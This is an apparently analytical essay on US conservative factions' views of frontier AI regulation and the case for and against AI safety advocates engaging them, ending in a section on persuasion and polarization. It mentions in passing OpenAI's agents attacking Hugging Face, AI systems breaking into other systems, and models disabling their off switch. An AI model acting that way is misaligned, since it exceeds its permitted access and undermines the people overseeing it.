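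Conservatives with different views of frontier AI risk could still support the same bill. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill that would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a public safety plan. Those with popular chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Developers would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to the state, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

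This may be the most practical way for safety advocates to work with religious conservatives, since neither group has to adopt the other's main concern. It also carries the risk Leicht saw in broad coalitions, that only the popular half becomes law. In Utah, the whole bill failed in the state Senate after the White House opposed it.

### National security conservatives

Conservatives who focus on national security fear that China will build the most powerful AI first, or that terrorists and hostile states will use American systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has stated their case against slowing down most clearly. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He argued that being first would help the country deal with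 the risks, particularly those from its adversaries. He had already rejected a pause, because other countries would continue.

Clayton's argument works better against some risks than others. A more advanced American system may help defend against a Chinese cyberweapon, but if the danger is a system that nobody can control, the leading country may be the first to build it. Clayton's conclusion therefore depends on whether a lead would give developers time to make their systems safe and whether they would use that time to do so.

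This group is more willing than the tech right to restrict companies. Senator Ted Cruz is one example. In 2024, he accused a British AI governance group of illegal foreign influence, but in September 2026, he said he hoped to make progress on a bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was drafting on nuclear and biological threats. Her proposal would require developers to work with government experts to test their models. "This is scary stuff," Cruz said on television that week, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

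They are even stricter about exports. In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely.

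Safety advocates who want to slow the race can support chip controls and weapons testing. Clayton's opposition to a pause suggests that national security conservatives would resist any slowdown that also applied to the United States. Yet chip controls could make an international limit easier to enforce. Governments can't check whether a country is secretly training a huge model unless they know where the chips are, and better export enforcement would help them find out.

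### Free-market think tanks

Free-market conservatives worry more about badly designed rules than about AI itself. They fear that dozens of conflicting state laws will burden small companies and delay useful products. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025 and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, has argued for a national standard that would override some state laws and require frontier developers to be open about safety. The foundation has taken grants for work on AI safety, so it does not dismiss the subject.

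According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. If state laws slow adoption only a little, nearly all of the saving disappears. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it does not show how much regulating a handful of frontier developers would cost.

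The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the bill in Congress closest to this view. It would require large developers to undergo audits, conduct safety assessments and report incidents. In return, states could not add obligations in those areas, though they could still protect minors. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that may go too far for many free-market conservatives.

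In November, Trahan, the Democratic author, proposed "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in force where they are stricter than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 30 days and a state's were 15, ordinary preemption would void the state's deadline, but floor preemption would keep it. A company that operates nationwide would then have to meet the strictest state's deadline, so anyone who wanted a single rulebook would not get one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December.

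Free-market conservatives and safety advocates could probably agree on transparency and independent audits for frontier developers. They are likely to disagree about licensing, liability and whether states may impose stricter rules.

### How the five groups compare

The table describes the typical view in each group. "Probably" marks an inference from the group's other positions.

| Group | Federal rules for frontier developers | Federal preemption of state AI laws | International limit on superintelligence |
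|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Few and light | For | Probably against, though some favor a voluntary slowdown |
| Populist conservatives | For, including tests and liability | Against | Divided; Bannon wants a pause |
| Religious conservatives | For child protection; less clear on severe risks | Probably against | No common position |
| National security conservatives | For tests of weapons and cyber risks | Divided | Against a pause |
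| Free-market think tanks | For transparency, within limits | For | Probably against |

The conservative factions in the table do not all agree on any policy. Federal testing for weapons risks comes closest to agreement, because populists and national security conservatives want it and some free-market conservatives could accept it. Preemption of state laws divides the right most evenly. The administration and congressional leaders have nevertheless tried to combine testing with preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

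### The Trump administration before the accord

The administration has consistently sided with the tech right on state AI laws. After the Senate rejected the proposed freeze in July 2025, the administration tried to achieve something similar without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws.

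None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. But the administration had an effect even without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

The White House also intervened against fellow Republicans. In February, it told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which it called "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator in the June primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. The White House's opposition evidently didn't end his career, but one local primary is weak evidence of what Republican voters think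 of frontier AI.

On other questions, the administration has been harder to predict. Leicht calls federal AI policy "erratic", with strict controls at some times and almost none at others. Trump had said he favored kill switches for AI systems. Yet in December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which many national security conservatives opposed.

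### What Trump said and what he signed

On September 14, 2026, Trump responded to the executives' calls for a slowdown by writing on Truth Social, his social network, that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and promised that nobody would stop AI during his presidency.

Fifteen days later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with senior executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

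Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the one-page document's four layers of oversight:

- The companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

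The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. But the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't appoint an auditor or set a common test. A company could choose a lenient auditor or ignore a strict one without breaking any law.

Trump exaggerated when he described the accord he signed as "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". At Hawley's hearing the next day, Blumenthal pointed out that companies could decide to stop being "morally bound".

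The accord is still hard to reconcile with the claim that fears about AI are a hoax. Someone can support protection against hackers and biological weapons without believing that AI might take over the world. But if AI always did what its developers intended, there would be little reason to monitor a model's alignment or worry that it might break into other systems by itself.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. This makes the debate about limits more confusing. Safety advocates use "superintelligence" for systems that would outperform people at nearly everything, and Hawley's bill defines it similarly, but in official documents the word may now refer to an ordinary chatbot. The order doesn't change the wording of statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’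 for AI Policy* (2026), so Congress can still define the term more narrowly.

### From the accord to December

On October 4, Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. They are also expected to review how companies report hacks and other AI incidents.

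The choice of Clayton moved responsibility for AI policy from a venture capitalist to an intelligence chief. That could help safety advocates who want the government to test for cyber and biological risks, but it offers little to those who want a pause, given Clayton's views. Trump also told the force to consult religious organizations and public interest groups, which gives religious conservatives a formal way to take part in the discussion. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, continued to advise the president.

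In November, the administration's relationship with Nvidia put it in conflict with Republicans in Congress. Huang resigned during a scandal over his ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and Nvidia's board reinstated him after Trump and Vance intervened. Lau and colleagues write that this strengthened the push for tighter chip controls, which even House Speaker Mike Johnson supported, though in September he had warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" with burdensome AI rules. The Commerce Department tightened one rule in November, to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers.

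## What is the case for engaging conservatives?

Advocates have four reasons to work with conservatives. Conservatives hold power needed to pass any American AI law. If they adopt the issue early, it may never turn partisan. They may notice mistakes that a left-leaning community overlooks. And they will have to live with advanced AI like everyone else, so they arguably deserve a say in it. These reasons call for different kinds of engagement. An advocate who only wants Republican votes can hire a lobbyist, but finding overlooked mistakes requires conservative colleagues.

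The argument from power is the most solid of the four. The best evidence that politically mixed groups do better work comes from Wikipedia, and advocates who have tried to persuade conservatives about AI risk mostly offer impressions of how it went.

### Laws need Republican votes

The argument from power is that reducing severe risks takes laws or international agreements, not just voluntary promises by companies, and that in the United States neither can pass without Republicans. With Democrats in control of Congress, overriding Trump's veto will still take two-thirds of both chambers. Even under a Democratic president, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither party has held 60 seats since 2010. If 52 Democratic senators all supported a bill on frontier AI, they would need eight Republicans to pass it. They would need 15 to approve a treaty limiting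 superintelligence, because treaties need two-thirds of the senators voting.

This is a reason to win over the eight Republicans most likely to vote yes, who may have little in common with populists or religious conservatives. It is equally a reason to win over Democrats when they hold the missing votes. It gives a think tank no reason to hire conservative researchers if a good lobbyist can do the job.

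It is also uncertain whether engagement changes votes. Republicans were skeptical of AI regulation before most of them had heard from a safety advocate. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which Republican local policymakers were significantly less supportive of government regulation of AI in general and also less supportive of rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". Local officials don't vote on federal laws, and the question about rules combined safety with fairness, a word many conservatives associate with the AI ethics camp. Still, advocates can't assume that Republicans oppose regulation only because nobody has explained the risks to them.

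Events may also persuade politicians more than advocates do. Ted Cruz's interest in testing models for nuclear and biological threats became public two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a bill has to be ready when such an event happens. Hawley had introduced his testing bill ten months before the attack, so he could press for a vote soon afterwards. Engagement probably helps most by putting a draft bill and a Republican sponsor in place before legislators are in a hurry.

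### Can conservatives claim the issue first?

Before the 2024 election, Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, worried that Republicans would turn against AI safety if Kamala Harris won, because they would group it with "woke" causes. He saw a good chance that, if Trump won, the new administration would lead on AI and Republicans would "fall in line". He compared this to the COVID-19 vaccines, which he thought would have met less opposition if Trump had won in 2020, because they would have been "Trump's vaccine".

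The argument depends on three premises: the issue is not yet partisan, people take their views on new issues from party leaders, and positions that parties adopt early tend to last. Researchers widely accept something like the first premise. For example, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies.

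The vaccine example doesn't fit the last premise well. Trump was president when the government funded the vaccines' development and when regulators authorized the first ones in December 2020. He had a very strong claim to early ownership, but many Republicans still turned against the vaccines after he left office. The example better fits the theory that people react to whichever party is in charge when a policy begins to affect them. If that is right, an accord that Trump signed in 2026 may do little to protect an AI law that a Democratic president enforces in 2029.

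Trump's victory has partly tested Rosenblatt's forecast. Republicans did not unite behind a single position, since Republican governors defended state AI laws that the administration was trying to override. The forecast may have been right about how Republicans would have reacted to a Harris administration, but nobody can observe that.

Rosenblatt thought that issues inevitably tend to become partisan. He hoped the parties would at least agree on safety and fight only about how much to combine it with progressive causes. To show left-leaning advocates how conservatives react to that combination, he asked them to imagine whether Democrats would support AI safety if it also meant banning gay marriage. The same thought experiment suggests a risk if conservatives made AI safety their own cause, because Democrats might well abandon it if it came with a conservative social agenda. Advocates who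 accept the argument should therefore want prominent Republicans to take up AI safety without making it a Republican cause.

### What does a one-sided community miss?

The third reason for engaging conservatives is that some of them would have reason to check assumptions that the rest of the group shares. People usually look harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike, so nobody has much reason to check an assumption that every member holds.

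The best-known version of this argument concerns psychology. In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015), Duarte, Crawford and colleagues reviewed the evidence on their own field and concluded that academic psychology once had considerable political diversity but lost nearly all of it within 50 years. They argued that this loss can make research less valid, for example when liberal values become embedded in it. On a questionnaire that treated trust in environmental regulators as a sign of rationality, conservatives would score as less rational even if they were not.

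The article drew 33 commentaries from other scholars. In a summary published by Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes a wider range of viewpoints at universities, the psychologists said they were surprised that most of the commentaries were quite supportive. Critics mainly stressed how difficult it would be to change the field. The response shows that the concern was respectable among psychologists, but a review can't measure how much better the research would be with more conservatives.

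The argument applies to only part of AI safety. Social psychologists often study political beliefs, so their own beliefs can easily affect the questions they ask. But a liberal and a conservative who test whether a model disables its off switch should get the same result. They are more likely to differ over how far to trust a federal regulator with the power to stop a company, whether China would keep an agreement, or whether mass unemployment counts as a catastrophe. Policy groups have to answer such questions all the time, so they have more to gain from political diversity than technical researchers do.

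#### Evidence from Wikipedia

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, measured the benefit of mixed groups directly. They studied more than 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science, treating the editors of each article as a team. They scored each editor's politics from −1 to +1 by comparing how much text the person had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. Editors who contributed only to the liberal articles were scored toward −1, those who contributed only to the conservative ones toward +1, and those who had contributed little to either stayed close to zero. They measured how politically mixed a team was by the variance of its editors' scores.

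A machine learning model then rated each article on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale. After the researchers controlled for article length, number of edits, number of editors and the editors' experience, mixed teams' articles had higher ratings. A one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19 for politics and about 2 for both social issues and science.

The benefit is smaller than the figure of 19 makes it sound. On this scale, one unit is the difference between a team of identical editors and a team split evenly between the two extremes, but the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the researchers entered the raw variance into their model, a rise from zero to 0.04 would bring a modest benefit, increasing the odds of a higher rating by about 12 percent for political articles and about 3 percent for science.

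The measure of politics was also weak. Shi and colleagues checked it by surveying editors, but only 28 replies could be compared with party identification, and the correlation was 0.35. The quality model matched the human rating in 63 percent of cases and was within one step in 91 percent. It was trained on ratings by Wikipedia's own editors, so an article could score well and still be wrong.

The discussion pages suggest why mixed teams did better. The most mixed third of teams covered a slightly narrower range of topics than the least mixed third but used a 23 percent more diverse vocabulary. Mixed teams also argued more but made fewer abusive comments, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and original research. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a qualitative comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, likewise describes political divisions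 among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength.

An AI think tank differs from Wikipedia in several relevant ways. Wikipedia's editors chose to work on their articles, and Shi and colleagues warn that people assigned to mixed teams might not do as well. Wikipedia also has one article on each topic, so editors who want to influence it have to deal with their opponents, but a conservative who loses an argument at a think tank can leave for another one. Wikipedia's moderators can enforce shared rules against either side, while at most think tanks the director can overrule a dissenter.

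In the survey of Wikipedia editors, conflicts were more bitter when a lone editor challenged a like-minded group, and they often ended with someone being banned. If offices work the same way, adding one conservative to a staff of twelve Democrats could produce the friction without much of the benefit. Hiring two or three conservatives and having a written procedure for recording and answering objections would come closer to the conditions that seemed to work on Wikipedia.

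#### An assumption that values will converge

A like-minded community might miss objections such as one in a conservative critique of alignment research published on LessWrong. The critique argues that well-known visions of a good future with AI assume that people's values will converge. Its main example is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown up further together.

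The two writers think that conflict between values is permanent and helps give human life meaning. They worry that an AI that satisfied each person separately would remove the need to compromise, so that people would stop growing through disagreement and social status would no longer serve a purpose. They would rather have AI help existing communities settle disputes and maintain their norms.

For example, suppose two groups in a town disagree about whether shops should open on Sundays. An AI that aimed for convergence might work out what both groups would think after long reflection and act on the answer. On the conservative view, the townspeople should keep arguing and voting about it, and the AI should at most help them do so. Even if the AI predicted the outcome perfectly, acting on that prediction would deprive them of the chance to decide for themselves.

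One defender of Yudkowsky's proposal replied that Yudkowsky only predicts that many disagreements would fade. Where they don't, the AI is supposed to act only on what people agree about. Another reader thought the conservative vision ignored the scale of the coming change, because competition in a world of superintelligent AI would eliminate traditional norms whatever people wanted. These are serious replies, so the critique may not have found a mistake, but it led people to defend an assumption they could otherwise have left unexamined.

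It is less clear that the field needed conservatives for this. Some researchers at Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, also want alignment research to replace the ideal of moral unity with managing conflict. They draw on the left-wing philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a very large quilt out of different pieces. A community could therefore find some of its blind spots by reading more widely.

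#### Misjudging Republicans

A group without Republicans has a harder time finding its mistakes about them. On a visit to Washington, Rosenblatt found Republican lawmakers and staffers much more willing than many effective altruists to consider that China's leader, Xi Jinping, might fear AI catastrophe. He guessed that when left-leaning advocates try to think like Republicans about China, they only imagine a stereotypical hawk. If so, they may never propose an international agreement to politicians who would have listened.

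Rosenblatt also thinks that right-of-center effective altruists understand their liberal colleagues better than their colleagues understand them, because they couldn't function in the movement otherwise. This is plausible for any small minority, but Rosenblatt has an interest in saying so because he offers to explain Republicans to the movement.

The biggest doubt about this argument is whether the conservatives who join would actually disagree. A group that hires only people who share its views on AI risk, its trust in expert institutions and its secular outlook may end up with Republican voters who question very little. Asking applicants what they think the field gets wrong would be a better way to find hidden mistakes than asking how they vote. The group could also pay outside conservatives to criticize its drafts, which is cheaper than changing its staff.

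### Should everyone affected have a say?

The argument from representation is that advanced AI will change people's lives in ways they can't escape, so those people should help decide what happens. This would include conservatives even if they had no power and no special insight. About a third of American adults place themselves on the right. When almost none of the people who choose which risks to study and which rules to propose come from that third, its members have reason to feel that others are deciding for them.

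This complaint is strongest where no election settles the question. Parents who dislike what a public school teaches can vote for a different school board. If their children learn mainly from an AI tutor, the company that trains the tutor decides which values it conveys, and the parents have no vote in that decision.

Policy groups only make proposals, which elected legislators accept or reject, and conservatives are well represented in Congress. Few people expect a gun rights group or an environmental charity to mirror the population. Supporters of engaging conservatives can reply that on technical subjects legislators mostly choose among options that experts have drafted, so those experts have real influence.

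The premise also supports priorities that its supporters may not want. American conservatives make up little more than 1 percent of the world's population. A community that wanted to represent everyone whose future is at stake would have to look first to people in India, Nigeria or Brazil, who have no vote in Congress. Advocates could answer that American voters matter more because their government regulates the leading companies, but that answer relies on the argument from power.

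Representation also depends on whom advocates treat as speaking for conservatives. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that Trump voters in Republican states are more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm (*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*). In the institute's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, only 32 percent of all voters agreed with a statement by Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed. The institute opposes the tech right and chose the statements itself, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But an advocate who consulted only investors and White House advisers could easily misjudge what Republican voters want.

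### Two attempts to persuade conservatives

Advocates who accept any of these arguments still have to work out what to say to conservatives, and two have described their attempts in detail.

AE Studio pitched alignment to Republicans in the months before the 2024 election. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes meetings with people from the House task force on AI, senior congressional staffers and think tank researchers. The company's staff first explained how AI works, including how little developers know about what happens inside their models and how reliably models improve with more data and computing power. They then gave examples of poor security at leading labs and of Chinese theft of American technology.

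AE Studio's staff learned to hold back their proposals until officials had absorbed how powerful AI might become. By their account, the officials then began suggesting measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute and preparations at the Pentagon. When lawmakers asked how to solve the technical problem, AE Studio proposed a public-private research program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

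The pitch appealed to national security and American leadership. AE Studio argued that a powerful AI that nobody controls would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one, so the United States should lead China in both capabilities and safety, and it saw no need to slow down. It hoped for alignment methods that also make systems more capable, since it expected Republicans to reject any that made them less capable. It also thought the messengers should be genuine conservatives, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be".

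Geoffrey Miller took almost the opposite approach. He is a conservative psychology professor who has followed AI since he worked on neural networks in graduate school. In September 2025, he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staffers. He argued that superintelligent AI would ruin five things his audience cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

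Miller began with extinction but moved on quickly because, in his experience, many people find it too speculative or distant. He spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived:

- **Education:** Students already use AI to avoid learning. Superintelligent tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of San Francisco instead of patriotism and Christian faith.
- **Work:** AI systems would take every job, including any new ones. Families would live on welfare from the government, and husbands would no longer be breadwinners. Miller compared these systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate.
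- **Marriage:** Young people who got used to perfect artificial partners would lose interest in human ones. (Miller advises a company that uses AI for matchmaking, which he distinguished from building superintelligence.)
- **Religion:** The people building AI treat it as a new god, but it could offer no real love, mercy or salvation.

He concluded that governments should shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide, and that the public should treat the people who build it as traitors. He rejected the idea of a race with China because he thought it would end in disaster for both countries, and that both would stop once they saw this.

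Both pitches appeal to conservative values, but they lead to opposite policies. A senator persuaded by AE Studio would spend more to stay ahead of China, while one persuaded by Miller would try to negotiate a halt. Advocates therefore can't treat "the conservative case" for AI safety as a single message. But the two policies may be easier to combine than they look. One reader of AE Studio's post noted that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, so a president can be tough on a rival and still sign an agreement that serves American interests.

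AE Studio said its approach had worked better than it first expected. Miller thought his talk had been "pretty successful", citing good questions and interest from conservative media. Neither had a comparison group. Staffers are often polite to visitors, and people who interview a speaker may simply want a lively guest. Both also spoke to audiences that suited their message, since congressional offices think about China and the conference attracts people who worry about family and faith. A better test would randomly assign one of the two pitches to each Republican office, then compare how many offices in each group sponsored AI bills over the following year.

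### Does it help to argue from conservative values?

Both pitches use moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from the audience's values instead of one's own. Researchers usually base such messages on moral foundations theory. In that theory, liberals give the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives also care a great deal about loyalty, authority and purity. For example, an environmentalist might tell conservatives that keeping the air clean is a patriotic duty.

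The evidence on other subjects is mixed. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of experiments, finds that moral appeals can change attitudes and behavior, particularly when the appeals match the audience's values. But in some of the experiments, arguments that didn't mention morality were at least as persuasive. Moral appeals also sometimes backfired with people who knew little about the subject or were hostile to the message.

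*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* concludes from two studies of messages about the 2016 presidential candidates that reframing can work, but the second study shows how hard the effect can be to establish. If matching an argument to the audience's values matters, an argument from loyalty should persuade conservatives more than liberals. In that study, the difference was not statistically significant on two of the three measures and only marginally significant on the third.

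AI advocates often want to avoid the polarization that has marked climate change. FORRT's replication database includes an entry, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, on a study of moral framing and environmental attitudes. In 2026, Voit and colleagues repeated the research with a preregistered plan. Across two studies, appeals to conservative values did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives.

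*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to a test on AI, specifically on support for its use in healthcare. In one experiment, emphasizing different moral foundations changed liberals' support but not conservatives'. A second test, designed to be stronger, had 200 conservatives read one of two short texts in favor of medical AI, one appealing to purity, tradition and loyalty and the other to fairness and care. Both texts were meant to make people more comfortable with AI, the opposite of what safety advocates want. The link between conservatism and aversion to AI may matter more to these advocates, because people who are already wary of AI need less persuading that it could be dangerous.

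#### Message tests on AI risk

Advocates have also tested messages about AI risk, but with weaker methods. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who picked the most and least compelling of four messages in each question. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The weapons result fits AE Studio's emphasis on national security, and the results for jobs and children fit Miller's emphasis on work and family.

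This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message could lower the result for its whole theme, as happened with mental health. The researchers also wanted advocates to talk about everyday harms.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the message-testing firm held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants recorded their reactions on a dial while they listened to a script. The first version cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Miller had used the same argument at the conference, where he said that every chief executive of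 a major AI company had warned of extinction.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. It reports that the story made catastrophic risks plausible to people who had dismissed them as scaremongering. But it published no group sizes or scores, and it also made other changes to the script for August. For example, it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The new story may well have made the difference, but the tests can't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

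The conservatives in these groups were more open to specific rules, such as federal testing or an emergency off switch, than to "more regulation" in general. Participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Some conservative men objected that American rules wouldn't bind China, but most of those men favored a binding international agreement. This gives some support to Rosenblatt's suspicion that advocates underestimate Republicans' openness to such an agreement.

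None of these tests shows whether arguing from conservative values in particular helps. The Hugging Face story presents evidence rather than appealing to loyalty or faith, and it reportedly worked where an appeal to authority had failed. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers a better design. The researchers first surveyed people to find out which values went with opposition to masks, and chose loyalty to America and personal liberty. They then compared videos based on those values with a purely scientific video and a control video that didn't mention the benefits of masks. An AI version could compare a patriotic message, a religious message, a plain account of the Hugging Face attack and an unrelated video. If the plain account worked as well as the patriotic and religious messages, advocates could spend less effort on sounding conservative and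 more on finding good examples.

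## What is the case against engaging conservatives?

Critics of outreach to the right fear that it will speed up the AI race, tempt advocates into misrepresenting their own views, drive away the left, or strengthen people whose other aims they oppose. Most of these objections concern a particular message or partner, and advocates can answer them by choosing a different message or partner. Advocates will find it harder to answer critics who think that conservative allies will adopt whatever position Trump takes, or that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. Some of these critics would rather commit to one party, while others would recruit labor unions and opponents of large technology companies.

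### Could appeals to American dominance speed up the race?

AE Studio told Republicans that the United States should lead China in both AI capabilities and AI safety. An official may remember only the part about capabilities. Officials can easily believe that AI will be powerful and that China wants it, and this belief supports things many of them already want, such as a bigger defense budget. The belief that nobody knows how to control such systems conflicts with those plans. A briefing on safety might therefore lead to more money for military AI. If China's government then raised its own spending, developers in both countries would have less time for testing.

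Defenders of engagement can reply that officials hear about the race with China all the time, so a few more briefings will hardly speed it up. But briefings too few to speed up the race are probably also too few to make AI safer.

A better reply is that many conservatives don't need to hear about dominance. A LessWrong thread, *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, opens with excerpts from The Verge's report on the September 2025 National Conservatism conference, where Miller gave his talk. According to the excerpts, nearly all the speakers deeply distrusted the technology industry, and the threat of Chinese dominance did not change their minds. Michael Toscano, the family policy researcher, complained that Americans were being asked to give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren" in order to beat China. The conference attracts people who think this way, so it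 is a poor guide to Republicans in general, but it shows that an advocate can talk to part of the right without promising to win an AI race with China.

National security conservatives are harder to persuade, because they want an American lead. Advocates could still ask them to protect American models from theft, which would slow China down without speeding up anyone else.

### Can advocates borrow conservative language honestly?

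Miller (2025) published the full text of his speech in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*. In it, he told the audience to treat developers of superintelligence as "apostates to our faith". A reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, the project of using technology to change human nature, and suggested that pretending to would be manipulative. Miller answered that he had considered himself an atheist for several decades and was now an agnostic. He said he did not object to modest genetic selection or various reproductive technologies, but did object to transhumanists who look forward to machines replacing humanity.

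Miller told the audience that he was a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He did not lie about himself, since he never said he was a Christian, but anyone who heard "our faith" could reasonably have taken him for a believer. A listener who later learned otherwise might trust the next speaker on AI risk less, even if that speaker was a believer.

Another reader challenged Miller's claim that people who know more about AI generally think it more likely to destroy humanity, pointing out that AI companies employ many people who know a great deal about AI and keep building it. Miller conceded that, to be strictly accurate, he should perhaps have said knowledge of AI risks and AI safety. Even the narrower claim proves little, since people who already worry about a danger are more likely to study it.

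Miller, who posts on LessWrong as geoffreymiller, thinks advocates should use different talking points and styles for liberals and conservatives, and can do so "with epistemic and ethical integrity". He talks to conservatives about the dignity of work, and would talk to liberals about the gap between AI trillionaires and the unemployed. An advocate can honestly make both arguments, because both follow from the prediction that AI will take most people's jobs.

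An advocate's messages to conservatives and liberals become incompatible when they assign blame. Someone who tells conservatives that AI is a project of San Francisco leftists can't consistently tell liberals that it is a project of Trump's billionaire friends. A simple test is whether the advocate would mind if each audience watched the speech given to the other. This is a realistic possibility, since the conference put Miller's talk on YouTube.

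This objection applies to liberals who imitate conservatives, and to policy groups that have too few conservatives and ask other people to imitate them, but not to conservatives who say what they think.

### Would support on the right cost support on the left?

Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong contributor, expected to like Miller's talk because he approved of appealing to conservatives in their own terms, but he was disappointed. Miller had said that AI should not be a partisan issue and then described it as something liberals were doing to conservatives. Sotala asked what would stop a liberal who had never thought much about AI from deciding it must be worth supporting because conservatives hated it as a leftist and globalist project.

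Miller replied that he wanted arguments that would appeal about equally to people with different values, and agreed that advocates should keep the issue from becoming partisan. Nobody had objected to Miller's passages on work and marriage, which liberals might also find worrying. But his reply did not address Sotala's concern about the passages that named liberals as the enemy, which would probably repel liberals however well the rest of the speech suited its audience.

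Some advocates go further and, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, think that no cause can have the support of both parties, so that every gain on the right causes a loss on the left. That is too strong as a general rule, since members of both parties want to keep advanced chips from China. Nobody has measured how much support AI safety loses on the left when a prominent conservative takes it up.

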